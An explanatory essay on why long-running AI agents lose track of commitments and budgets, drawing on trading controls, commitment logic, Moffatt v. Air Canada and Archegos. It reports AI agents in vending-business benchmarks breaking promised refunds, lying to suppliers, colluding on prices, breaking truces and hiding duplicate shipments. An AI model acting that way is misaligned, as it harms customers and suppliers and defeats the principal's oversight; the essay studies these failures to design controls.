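# How long-running AI agents lose track of commitments and exposures, and what trading controls suggest

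## Long-running agents and the life of a trade

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through software tools over many steps, without a person approving each one. It may write code, answer customers, buy supplies or manage accounts. It acts for a principal, which is a person or firm, and may bind that principal to a delivery date, a refund or a price held open until Friday. A commitment is something one party owes another, now or once a condition is met. The principal's exposure is the amount it could lose or owe because of what it holds and has promised. An agent that works for days across many accounts can lose track of both commitments and exposure.

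Trading firms have had a similar problem for much longer. A trader also commits someone else's money, often many times a day, and no sensible firm relies on the trader's memory of the deals. Firms keep records that the trader does not control, compare them with outside records, limit how much any one person may commit, and have someone else do the checking. How far these controls apply to AI agents depends on how agents and trades work.

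### How an agent runs

An agent is built around a language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own the model cannot send an email or place an order, and it retains nothing from one call to the next. The software around it, called a harness or scaffold, carries out actions and keeps a record of them. Suppose a firm has an agent buy valves for its workshops. The harness sends the model the firm's instructions, a list of tools (email, a purchasing system, a spreadsheet) and the history so far. The model produces a tool request, such as an email asking a supplier for a quote on 400 valves. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the history and calls the model again with the longer text. On a long job this cycle may repeat thousands of times.

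At each step, a model can take into account only as much text as fits in its context window. Emails, web pages and error messages fill it up. When it is nearly full, many harnesses use compaction, in which the model summarizes the older text and the harness replaces the original with the summary. A summary might record that the agent ordered valves from the second supplier but omit the quantity, the date the price expires and the cancellation fee. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of 435 works on agents with lasting memory, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that this kind of condensing can delete the exact identifier or date that a later action needs, while the summary still scores well on general tests of recall.

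*SentinelBench, a Benchmark for Long-Running Monitoring Agents*, a Microsoft benchmark by Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, provides limited experimental evidence of the problem. Agents watched simulated websites and acted when something changed. Some tasks required only the current page, such as checking whether a share had passed $300. Others required the agent to remember an earlier value, such as the starting price when checking whether the share was up 10%, which can be hard for agents that trim their context heavily. GPT-4o and a small Qwen model did noticeably worse on the tasks that required memory, while the stronger GPT-5.4 did slightly better on them. The tasks lasted ten minutes by default, so the results are weak evidence of how well an agent would keep track of a price it noted three days ago.

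Many agents also keep notes in files on disk, such as a to-do list or a progress log, which they write with one tool and read back with another. These files survive compaction and the end of a session, after which the harness starts again with an empty window. They help only if the agent wrote them accurately and reads them at the right moment. Ding and colleagues distinguish agents that reset after each task from "always-on" agents, whose behaviour depends on the memories, permissions, credentials and open commitments left by earlier work. An agent that runs for only five minutes every morning is always-on in this sense if yesterday's notes affect what it does today.

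A firm can also run many copies of one model in parallel. Each copy has its own context window, so information passes between copies only through channels that the harness provides. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) described 1,000 agents that together produced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. One agent led the other 999, and each worked on its own virtual machine without internet access. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a common database, and they sent their proofs to a common code repository, where a grader checked them.

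An earlier attempt at the same theorem had shown the need for shared records. Agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively until the researchers moved them to a platform with a shared graph of which statements still needed proof and which were ready to work on. This remedy is easier to apply in mathematics, where a grader can determine whether a piece of work is finished, than in purchasing, where no grader can determine whether a supplier regards an email as an order.

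### How long agents now work unaided

Agents now work for days of clock time. The thousand-agent run took 28.7 hours without a researcher steering it, although the agents started with 47 proved lemmas from the earlier attempt and the harness sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining. The earlier attempt took 11 days. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes its model Claude as working "largely autonomously" throughout, but Martin writes that the work relied on direction from a researcher, so the 11 days are not a clear example of unaided work. Hu (2026), in *Harness-of-Harness*, reports a multi-day run in which coding agents built a first-person-shooter game without human intervention, over more than 70 rounds of planning, coding and testing.

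Everyday use looks more modest. *I Let Agents Run Eight Repos for Five Months* (Holloran, 2026) describes a small computer that starts an unattended agent session five times a day to work on eight of Holloran's code repositories. The agent fixes faults and proposes changes, which Holloran reviews and merges. These accounts show that agents can work for long periods on tasks that a computer or a reviewer can check, but none of them concerns an agent that makes promises to outside parties.

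The best-known measure of how well AI agents handle long tasks is based on how long the tasks take a human expert, not how long the agent runs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports an agent's 50% time horizon, which is the task length, in human time, at which the agent has a 50% chance of success. METR estimates this by running the agent on over a hundred software tasks and fitting a curve to the results. The agent typically finishes several times faster than the person would. Maldaner and colleagues cite a rise in this horizon from four seconds in 2019 to more than sixteen hours in 2026, although METR called values above sixteen hours unreliable with the tasks it had in May.

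METR has since published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in *The Information* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models still fall short of people on work that calls for judgment. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) objects that figures from inside companies are far lower. It finds that, at 80% success, estimates on METR's scale are 33 times the task length that OpenAI measured in its own work and 41 times Google's. Some gap is expected, since METR itself says its tasks are much cleaner than most paid work.

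Neither side of that dispute settles whether an agent can keep track of what it owes. A 50% success rate is reasonable for measuring research progress but far too low for promises to customers, and METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks to measure one. METR also counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent with a thousand small contracts is in the same position, where each contract may be easy but the total is hard to keep track of.

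Much of a commitment's life is also spent waiting, and agents have particular weaknesses there. In 20 of the 100 SentinelBench tasks, the awaited event never comes, and the agent passes only if it is still watching at the end. GPT-5.4 passed only 70% of these when its only way to wait was to sleep for a set time, because it tended to report back early. Every other combination of model and tool passed at least 95%. When Maldaner and colleagues stretched the tasks to as long as 40 minutes, GPT-5.4 completed 56 of the 100 with the sleep tool and 69 with a tool that watched the page for changes.

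### From order to settlement

A trader at a bank wants to buy 10,000 shares in a company for the bank's own account. The trader enters an order, which is an instruction to buy a given quantity, usually with a maximum price. Software checks the order against the trader's limits and sends it to a stock exchange, often through an outside broker. The order executes when the exchange matches it with orders to sell. It may execute in pieces, such as 6,000 shares at $50.00 and 4,000 at $50.02. Once both pieces have executed, the bank owes $500,080 and has a claim on 10,000 shares, although neither the money nor the shares have moved yet.

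The two sides then confirm the trade by checking that they agree on the security, quantity, price, settlement date and accounts. Bank staff compare the broker's details with the bank's own entry and follow up on any mismatch. For exchange trades, a clearing house usually becomes the buyer to every seller and the seller to every buyer, so neither side depends on the other to pay. Settlement, the exchange of shares for cash, normally takes place one business day after a US share trade. If the seller has no shares to deliver, settlement fails and the obligation stays open.

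Other contracts stay open much longer. In a futures contract, the two sides agree today on a price for a later date. Until then, the clearing house collects cash to cover losses, called margin, from whichever side the market has moved against. A firm can therefore owe more each day on a deal it made months ago.

Banks divide this work among three groups, though the boundaries vary from firm to firm. In the front office, salespeople deal with clients and traders decide what to buy and sell. The middle office works out what the resulting positions are worth, how much the firm could lose on them and whether the traders have stayed within their limits. The back office confirms the trades, settles them by moving the money and securities, and keeps the books. It also checks the books against statements from brokers, clearing houses and other banks.

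Several people therefore hold separate records of the same trade, and they have no common reason to make the same mistake. If the trader books 1,000 shares when 10,000 were sold on the exchange, the broker's message shows the error, whatever the trader believes.

### The comparison with rogue traders

In a blog essay reprinted by O'Reilly, McCallum argues that agents and rogue traders pose similar threats to the firms that employ them. A rogue trader loses money, hides the loss, trades again to win it back and loses more, until some outside event exposes the losses. Nick Leeson did this for three years at Barings, the British bank that collapsed in 1995. McCallum calls the wider danger Rogue Operator Threat and expects it to reach further than rogue trading did, because almost any business may employ agents, not just the investment banks that employ traders.

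A trader and a long-running AI agent both act on authority that somebody else has delegated. Both have discretion, because delegating would save little work if every step needed approval. Both may also be able to influence the records of their own actions. McCallum imagines an agent that enters fictitious sales orders, which nobody notices until a budget review or an investor's due diligence prompts someone to check whether the orders exist. Losses can build up unnoticed in the meantime.

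Long-running agents involve delegation and discretion almost by definition. Whether an agent controls the record depends on how a firm sets it up. Martin's agents could write notes to one another in the shared database, but a separate grader decided whether a proof counted. The essay offers the least evidence for the claim about slow, unseen losses. The sales-order case is hypothetical, and the real incidents McCallum mentions, in which agents deleted emails and wiped a production database, were noticed as they happened.

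McCallum also borrows remedies from the trading floor. Trading firms separate duties and make traders take time off, because a fraud that needs daily upkeep may surface when the trader behind it is away. For agents, the essay proposes human approval beyond, say, ten orders an hour, people who cross-check everything the agent does, and either a periodic purge of the agent's memory or a replacement agent. The purge suits agents badly because, if an agent's memory holds the only list of its promises, its successor won't know what the firm owes, whereas a trader who goes on holiday leaves the bank's books behind. People also couldn't easily cross-check a thousand agents at work. In Martin's experiment, a classifier (an automated filter) checked every shell command and file edit before it ran, and a second automated monitor reviewed the agents' actions.

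The comparison between agents and traders is weakest on motive. Traders who hid losses knew about them, but an agent that overcommits its principal often does so by mistake, because compaction dropped a date or a second copy never saw the first copy's order. Some trading controls work in both cases. Checking against the broker's record, for example, finds a forgotten trade as readily as a concealed one. Forced leave and the threat of dismissal act on people who have something to conceal, so they would probably do little for a forgetful agent.

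Some practitioners would dispute that agents lack a motive. In the Risk.net report *Treat AI models as would-be hackers, says quant*, Alexander Sokol, founder of the risk-software company CompatibL, urges banks to watch frontier models as closely as they watch for rogue traders, fraudsters and hackers because, he says, the models can hide their behaviour and lie. If even a small share of failures involve hiding or lying, a firm cannot base its controls on the agent's own reports.

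Firms record a share trade as numbers in fixed fields, but an agent also often commits its principal in ordinary language, which is harder to interpret. Two careful readers could disagree about whether "We should be able to take 400 by the 14th" is an order.

| Stage | A share trade | An agent buying valves by email |
|---|---|---|
| Order | The trader enters a quantity and a price limit in a standard form | The agent writes a message in its own words |
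| Execution | The exchange matches the order and reports the deal | The supplier replies "fine", or starts work without replying |
| Confirmation | The back office compares the broker's details with the bank's entry | Nobody compares anything unless the firm has arranged it |
| Settlement | Shares move against cash on a fixed date | Valves and an invoice arrive, perhaps weeks later |

No exchange or clearing house records the valve order. The supplier has a copy of the email, and the firm's bank will eventually record a payment, but until then there may be no independent list of what the firm owes.

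## What a commitment is and when an agent has broken one

Whether the firm owes anything for its valves depends on what the agent and the supplier wrote to each other and what has happened since. Researchers in multi-agent systems, the branch of computer science that studies how programs, people and organisations deal with one another, developed a notation for such questions long before language models could write emails. The notation treats a promise as existing between two parties, regardless of what either remembers.

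### The parts of a commitment

Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, writes a commitment as C(x, y, G, p). The debtor, x, owes it to the creditor, y, to bring about p, a state of affairs called the discharge condition. G is the context group, the community whose rules apply and which settles disputes between x and y. For the valve order, G might be everyone subject to the same commercial law. Singh's "agents" include organisations, so x can be a firm.

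*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* uses a later form, C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent), in which the debtor commits to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. Suppose the agent offers to pay $12,000 within 30 days if the supplier delivers 400 valves by the 14th, and the supplier accepts. The firm's commitment is then:

C(firm, supplier, 400 valves delivered by the 14th, $12,000 paid within 30 days of delivery)

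The supplier has probably also committed to deliver, with the firm as creditor. One order therefore tends to create at least two commitments, and the agent needs to track them all.

Singh requires people to judge the discharge condition "in the world, not in the mind of any agent", so the condition's exact wording matters a great deal. Singh treats making the sky green and making it appear green to the creditor as different commitments. Similarly, a promise to pay differs from a promise to send a payment instruction. If a firm sends the instruction but the bank rejects the transfer, the firm has kept only the second promise.

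A forgotten commitment therefore also stays in force. Singh describes offering a student a research assistantship by post. The offer binds the sender once the letter is mailed, before the student knows about it. If the letter is lost, the sender may avoid being held to the promise, but only because nobody else knows of it, and anyone who produced the letter could prove it. Castelfranchi's test is stricter: the person receiving the promise must want what is promised, and both sides must know this. The lost letter would fail that test. A firm that employs agents is safer using Singh's version, because an email that its agent sent and forgot is still in the recipient's inbox.

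Some commitments are never put into words. Singh calls these implicit and gives the example of not cutting in line at a bus stop. A shop's custom of refunding customers for spoiled food may be another example.

### The valve order from start to finish

When the supplier accepts, the firm's commitment is active but conditional. The firm owes no money yet, though it would be unwise to spend the $12,000 on something else. If the 14th passes without a delivery, the commitment expires. If the valves arrive on the 12th, the commitment becomes due, or "detached" in the field's terminology, and the firm owes the money outright. The table gives the main operations on a commitment. Six come from Singh's 1999 paper, and his 2019 lecture slides, *Service-Oriented Computing*, also list "detach".

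| Operation | Who brings it about | In the valve order |
|---|---|---|
| Create | The debtor, usually by saying or writing the right words | The firm's offer, once accepted, puts it under a conditional commitment |
| Detach | Whoever meets the condition | The supplier delivers on the 12th, and the firm owes $12,000 |
| Discharge | The debtor, by doing what it promised | The $12,000 reaches the supplier |
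| Cancel | The debtor, within the rules on cancelling | The firm withdraws on the 5th and pays any agreed fee |
| Release | The creditor or the context group | The supplier waives the bill |
| Delegate | The new debtor or the context group | A sister company takes over the payment |
| Assign | The creditor, if authorised, or the context group | The supplier sells the invoice to a finance company, which the firm must now pay |

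A party can perform most of these operations just by announcing them, but Singh points out that a debtor usually cannot discharge a commitment that way. This matters for language models because their output is text. An agent that writes "invoice paid" in its log has not discharged its commitment to pay unless the payment also went through.

The effect of cancelling depends on timing. In *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, a debtor that cancels a commitment while it is still conditional terminates it, but a debtor that cancels after the condition has come true violates it. If the firm withdraws on the 5th, it may owe a fee, but if it withdraws on the 13th, with the valves already in its warehouse, it is in breach. An agent that does not know whether the valves have arrived cannot tell whether cancelling would terminate the commitment or violate it. The parties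 can also suspend a commitment, for instance while they argue about faulty valves, and reactivate it later. A commitment may be easiest to lose track of while it is suspended, because nothing falls due until somebody reactivates it.

In Singh's later account, a debtor who delegates a commitment remains ultimately responsible for it, so the firm still has to pay if its sister company does not. When an agent hands the payment to another copy of itself, the debtor does not change, because both copies act for the same firm. Assignment can make an agent's correct note outdated. If the supplier sells the invoice after the agent writes a note to pay the supplier, an agent that follows the note will pay the wrong party.

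### Goals, plans, notes and instructions

A commitment in a context window is one line of text among many. The line "Pay the supplier $12,000 by Friday" might record a debt, but it might equally be a goal, a step in a plan, an old note or an order from the principal.

*Commitments for MAS*, a retrospective on this research, distinguishes psychological commitment, which is internal to one agent, from social commitment, which a debtor owes a creditor. AI researchers had traditionally used "commitment" in the psychological sense. An agent can drop its own goal as soon as it finds a better one, but a debtor can cancel a social commitment without breaching it only if the creditor agrees or a rule allows it.

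A plan is a way of reaching a goal, such as including the invoice in Thursday's payment run. The agent can change the plan as long as the supplier gets its money on time. A stored fact is only the agent's record of the $12,000 debt. Deleting that record, or writing one by mistake, doesn't change what the firm owes.

An instruction is between the principal and the agent, so it does not change what the firm owes the supplier. If the principal tells the agent to hold all payments until the end of the month, the supplier's invoice still falls due on the original date. The agent then has a good reason for paying late, but the firm is still in breach.

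Compaction can blur these distinctions. Suppose a summary reduces "supplier accepted our offer to pay $12,000 on delivery by the 14th" to "plan: buy valves, budget $12,000". The summary keeps the amount but turns a commitment into a plan, which the agent may later revise without telling anyone.

### Whose promise it is

When software writes a promise, someone still has to decide who the debtor is, meaning the party bound by it. One answer comes from a small-claims dispute in British Columbia. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot said customers could claim the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but a page it linked to ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied for the reduction, and Air Canada refused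 it.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". Rivers held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

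Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, and Rivers did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. A firm is liable for negligent misrepresentation if it owes someone a duty of care and carelessly misleads them, and they lose money by reasonably relying on what it said. The claim would probably have failed if Moffatt had read the linked page first and known that the chatbot was wrong, whereas a commitment in Singh's sense does not depend on reliance. Honouring the chatbot's answer would have cost the airline about as much as losing the case did. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the reduced fare. Rivers awarded the difference of C$650.88, which interest and fees brought to C$812.02.

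The decision has limited weight as a precedent. Business Law Today points out that it does not come from a court. Air Canada also failed to produce the contract terms it relied on, so Rivers did not have to decide whether they could override the chatbot. The case also involved a chatbot that misstated a refund policy, rather than an agent that ordered 400 valves. A supplier with a written order would more likely argue that the firm had made a contract through its agent, a question that *Moffatt* leaves open.

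Even so, a firm would be wise to assume that it, rather than its software, is the debtor (x in the notation). Moffatt, the creditor, had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and used it as evidence. A firm whose agent has lost track of a promise may likewise learn of it from the creditor's records.

### Forgetting, misjudging and refusing

Suppose the valves arrived on time but the supplier never received its $12,000. There are three possible causes inside the firm, and the supplier can't tell which one occurred.

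The agent may have forgotten the promise because compaction dropped it and the agent never reopened the file where it had noted it. Or it may have misjudged when the money was due, perhaps because the delivery note went to a warehouse inbox it does not read, or because it counted the 30 days from the wrong date. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reports both forgotten orders and misread delivery schedules in an early simulation of an agent running a shop. Alternatively, the agent may have known the money was due and chosen not to pay.

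The firm is in breach in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Telling the cases apart requires knowing what information the agent had when it failed to pay. Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run simulated and real businesses, applies a similar test to lies. Because models often misremember prices, its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number on purpose. In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 paid a supplier $1.35 per soda, then thirteen steps later told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00. It had asked the first supplier for that lower price and failed to get it, so it is unlikely to have simply misremembered.

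The same test works for promises, but less conclusively. If the promise was not in the agent's context window on the due date, the agent cannot have been refusing to keep it at that moment, though it may have failed to look it up. If the promise was in the window, the agent may have refused, but it may also have overlooked the text, as models sometimes do. Reasoning that mentions the promise and argues against keeping it is much stronger evidence of refusal.

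A firm can also show the agent the promise and the delivery note together and ask it to deal with them. An agent that had forgotten the debt, or thought the valves were still on their way, will probably pay. If the agent still doesn't pay, and nothing prevents it from paying, a memory fault no longer explains the failure. This test is imperfect because a request from the principal may change the agent's mind as well as refresh its memory.

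### Refunds in a simulated vending business

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* tests whether an agent can run a small business for a simulated year. The agent starts with $500 and one vending machine in San Francisco. It looks for suppliers online, orders by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and pays a daily fee of $2. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for more than ten days in a row. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the terms, deliveries run late, and customers demand refunds. The agent has tools for notes and reminders. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, far more than early models could handle coherently.

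The agent's instructions make its bank balance at the end of the year the only measure of its success, so every refund lowers its score. As of late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest average balance, at $15,515. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could reach about $63,000, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

The clearest refusal involves Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026. According to Inc., the model offered a customer a $3.50 refund, then thought it over and decided not to pay. The offer was an explicit promise of a fixed sum, and the model had not forgotten it. One refund is weak evidence of a habit, although Andon Labs did list lying to customers about refunds among the model's concerning actions.

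Claude Opus 4.8 behaved better and earned less. *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports no instance of the deception Andon Labs had seen in recent Claude models, although Opus 4.8 still fixed prices with competitors. It kept poor records, rewriting the same strategy document about 100 times per run and accumulating a dozen overlapping notes, some with nearly identical names. It also went through more than twice as many compactions at the maximum reasoning setting as at the next setting down, where it earned much more. Andon Labs hypothesizes that long reasoning filled the context window, so the model forgot things sooner.

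If an agent left a promised refund unpaid, the first explanation to check would be forgetting for Opus 4.8 and refusal for Opus 4.6. The customer would not get the money in either case, and a firm that counted only unpaid refunds could not tell the two models apart.

Andon Labs also found that when Opus 4.8 turned down unethical actions, it seemed to be afraid of the consequences, whereas older Claude models had often given ethical reasons. An agent that keeps promises for fear of punishment might stop keeping them once it concludes that nobody is checking.

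Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Claude Fable 5 giving another reason not to pay. It reasoned that it could skip a payment "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". This reasoning casts doubt on whether there was a creditor. The customers were in fact simulated, so the benchmark is weaker evidence about how the model would treat real people. The same reasoning would do harm if an agent in a live business mistook its work for a test.

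Later models refunded very little. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six competitive runs. In September, Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5 refused refunds and that xAI's Grok 4.7 refused most of them.

These figures mix two kinds of conduct. An agent that promises a refund and keeps the money has broken an explicit commitment. If it rejects a complaint, it may not have promised anything, although it may still have broken the law or an implicit commitment that customers would expect of any shop. To tell how often Opus 5 broke its commitments, we would need to compare the $8.54 total with the refunds it had agreed to pay.

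OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol is a clearer example of a broken promise, because it sold stock that it had promised to pull from sale. It also kept goods that suppliers had never charged it for. It had made no promise about those goods, so any duty to tell the suppliers would come from custom or law.

The scoring alone does not seem to explain all this. The agents could gain only by having more cash, but GPT-6 Astra had the same instructions and the highest average balance, and Andon Labs says that it never lied.

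### Truces between vending machines

In Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run vending machines at the same location, and each gets its own score. They can email one another, trade and agree on prices. TechFeed reports that a round on July 24, 2026 ended with balances of about $7,400 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

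Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of one agreement between the three. All of them were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Sol can hardly have forgotten an agreement it had just proposed, or misread when it applied.

The next events are harder to classify. Opus 5's water sales fell to zero overnight, according to *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian retelling of the TechCrunch story. Opus 5 accused Sol of manipulation and then matched the price of $2.14. Sol complained to the simulated management and demanded penalties against Opus 5. Management sent its standard reply that it might or might not act on the report, and it never intervened.

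Whether Opus 5 broke the truce depends on whether each agent promised to hold the floor unconditionally or only while the others did, which they may never have specified. If the promise was unconditional, both Sol and Opus 5 broke it. If it was conditional, Sol's cut freed Opus 5 to follow and only Sol was at fault, although Сизов's account treats both cuts as breaches.

The same ambiguity affects the totals. TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, against two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. The gap is large enough to suggest a real difference between the models, but the counts depend on whether retaliation is treated as a breach, and a model that enters more truces has more to break. Opus 5 entered such schemes readily, proposing or joining price cartels in all six of its Arena games, according to Andon Labs.

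It is also unclear whether anyone should want these promises kept. Price-fixing between competitors is illegal in the United States, and TechRepublic reports that Opus 5 recognised at one point that the agreement could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels. Whether Sol owed the others a price of $2.15 depends on Singh's context group, because it did among the three machines but not under US law. Customers also gained from the lower price. A broken truce is therefore decent evidence of whether a model keeps its word but poor evidence of whether it serves its principal well. A principal should be more worried that its agent made the agreement than that it broke it.

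The September models did better on this point. Opus 5.5 considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times in its Arena games, and GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 didn't collude either. But all three deceived suppliers, so a model that doesn't collude may still be dishonest in other dealings.

### What a better record can fix

A better record is the natural remedy for forgetting. Claudius, an agent that ran a small shop for Anthropic, struggled in its first phase. Anthropic then gave it a customer relationship management system, which sales departments use to track customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders. The company thought a lack of such tools had probably caused much of the trouble. Such a system helps an agent that would pay if it remembered to. It also helps one that misjudges due dates, provided someone enters the deliveries.

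Better memory does little to make an agent pay once it has decided not to, and may even make it refuse more consistently. Andon Labs found that Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its own notes. Notes survive compaction, so a model that reads them carefully would apply the policy more reliably than one that forgets them.

A firm can detect both failures by keeping its own list of promised refunds and comparing it with the payments from its bank account. The missing $3.50 shows up whether the agent forgot to pay it or chose to keep it. If the agent still doesn't pay after a reminder, the firm can take the decision away from it and have ordinary software pay every refund the agent has agreed to. This would have caught Opus 4.6, but it would miss an agent that turns customers down at the start, because rejected complaints never get onto the list. To find those cases, the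 firm also has to record what customers asked for.

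## What an exposure is and how it adds up across accounts

A firm's exposure is the total of its promises across every agent and account that can commit it. With a list of its promises, the firm can check them one at a time, but it needs the total to know whether it can meet them all.

Exposure is easy to confuse with position, spending and risk. A position is what one account holds or owes at a given time, such as 400 valves in the warehouse. Spending is money that has already left the bank. Risk also includes how likely a loss is. A firm that has ordered $12,000 of valves from a reliable supplier has an exposure of $12,000, even though it has spent nothing yet and its risk is low.

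The first part of an exposure is amounts already held or paid. If the firm pays for its valves in advance and the supplier goes bankrupt before delivering, the firm loses the money. A payment counts against a budget even after the valves arrive, because the firm cannot spend the same money twice. The second part is open orders, which the supplier has accepted but the two sides have not settled. The third is offers that the other side may still accept. These contingent commitments are the easiest to leave out because the supplier decides whether they become debts.

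### Twenty agents and one budget

Suppose twenty purchasing agents share a budget of $60,000, and each has a cap of $5,000. Each agent has paid $2,000, has $1,500 of orders awaiting delivery and has made $1,000 of offers that suppliers haven't answered.

| What the firm counts | Each agent | All twenty | Against the $60,000 budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | $2,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 left |
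| Payments and orders | $3,500 | $70,000 | $10,000 over |
| Payments, orders and open offers | $4,500 | $90,000 | $30,000 over |

No agent has broken its cap, and each still has $500 left under it. An agent that looks up the total payments will conclude that $20,000 remains, although the firm has already ordered more than it can pay for. The caps could not protect the budget, because twenty caps of $5,000 allow $100,000 of purchases. Caps of $3,000 would protect it, but then no agent could buy a $4,000 pump, even if the other nineteen had bought nothing. Having each agent reserve money from a shared total before making an offer avoids that problem.

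The $90,000 is a worst case. A manager might reasonably expect suppliers to accept only half the offers, for a total of $80,000, but suppliers' decisions may not be independent. If all twenty agents have offered a fixed price for steel parts and the market price then drops, every supplier has a reason to accept at once. Suppliers will let the offers lapse if the price rises, so the firm tends to get the most acceptances when it could buy the parts for less elsewhere.

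An agent can also expose the firm to more than it means to spend. It might send the same $1,000 offer to two suppliers, intending to buy from whichever answers first. Until it withdraws one of the offers, the exposure is $2,000.

### Counting money when the order goes out

Many state and local governments in the United States use encumbrance accounting to deal with this problem. When a department issues a purchase order, the accounts office encumbers the amount, meaning it sets the money aside. When the invoice arrives, the office replaces the encumbrance with the actual cost and releases any difference. The department's available budget is its original budget minus what it has spent and what is still encumbered.

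A private company's ordinary accounts, by contrast, usually record a debt when the goods arrive, so open orders do not appear among its debts.

Encumbrance accounting would have stopped the twenty agents after $20,000 of their $30,000 in orders, but it would not have counted the open offers. Some governments also record a "pre-encumbrance" when an employee requests a purchase, before any order exists. The equivalent for an agent is to set money aside when it sends an offer.

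This ties up money that the firm may never need. An agent that makes ten offers for every one accepted would soon use up its budget without buying much, and money set aside for a forgotten offer stays unavailable until somebody releases it. Giving every offer a short expiry date would help with both problems.

### Gross and net exposure

Gross exposure is the total size of all positions and commitments, regardless of direction. Net exposure subtracts those in one direction from those in the other. Suppose one of a firm's agents agrees to buy 400 valves for $12,000 and another agrees to sell 400 valves to a customer for $14,000. The firm's gross exposure is $26,000. On a net basis, it owes nothing and expects to gain $2,000.

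The net figure is a good guide if both deals go through. But if the supplier fails to deliver, the firm still owes the customer 400 valves and may have to buy them elsewhere at a higher price. Netting is safest when both debts are between the same two parties and their contract lets them settle the difference. Otherwise, it assumes that one deal will hold even if the other fails. Gross exposure can overstate the risk of a well-matched set of deals, so a firm needs both figures.

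### How Archegos spread its exposure over a dozen banks

Archegos Capital Management was a family office, a firm that invests one family's money. It managed the fortune of the New York investor Bill Hwang. When it defaulted in March 2021, several large banks lost over $10 billion in total, according to a Federal Reserve letter to bank supervisors. The fullest account from inside a bank is Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which a special committee of directors commissioned after the bank lost about $5.5 billion. The *Complaint* (2022) filed by the SEC, the US markets regulator, covers Archegos's dealings with the other banks. It consists of allegations, but a jury convicted Hwang of fraud and market manipulation in July 2024. *Founder And Head Of Archegos Capital Management Bill Hwang Sentenced*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York,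 reports that he received an 18-year prison term and had defrauded at least nine banks. Hwang has appealed, according to Finance News Network's *Hwang Seeks Presidential Pardon After Fraud Conviction*.

Archegos placed most of its bets through total return swaps, in which a bank pays the client when a share rises and the client pays the bank when it falls. The bank normally buys the shares itself, so its gains and losses on them offset the payments. The bank still loses money if the shares fall and the client cannot pay. To guard against this, the client deposits initial margin at the start, and either side can demand more margin as the price moves.

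Archegos had swap agreements with about a dozen banks. Each bank could see the positions Archegos held with it, but little or nothing of its positions elsewhere. The swaps also hid the positions from the public. Investors in the United States must disclose a holding of more than 5% of a company's shares, so Archegos generally switched from shares to swaps as it neared that level. Its gross exposure grew from about $10 billion at the end of March 2020 to over $160 billion on March 22, 2021, on capital of $36 billion. By its own estimate, it then had exposure to more than half the available shares of the media company ViacomCBS.

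That one exposure came to $28.6 billion across all the banks, by the SEC's figures. Credit Suisse gives $5.1 billion for the same day, evidently counting only its own share, so it saw less than a fifth of the total.

Several banks asked about the rest and got false answers. The SEC alleges that Archegos's risk chief told six of them that its largest position was 35% of its capital. In January 2021 the true figure was over 60%. One bank employee noticed in public records that the main disclosed owners of GSX Techedu, a Chinese education company, were banks, which suggested that they had bought the shares to cover swaps with somebody. The employee worried that Archegos might have exposure to almost 20% of the company. Archegos actually had about 59%, but its head trader blamed other investors, and the bank let it buy more.

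### The offset that disappeared

Credit Suisse also made a netting mistake unrelated to the other banks. In 2019 Archegos held shares that would gain if prices rose (long positions) and swaps that would gain if prices fell (short positions). Because the two partly offset each other, the bank agreed to cut the initial margin on the swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. This looked cautious at the time because total margin was almost three times the bank's expected loss in a severe crash.

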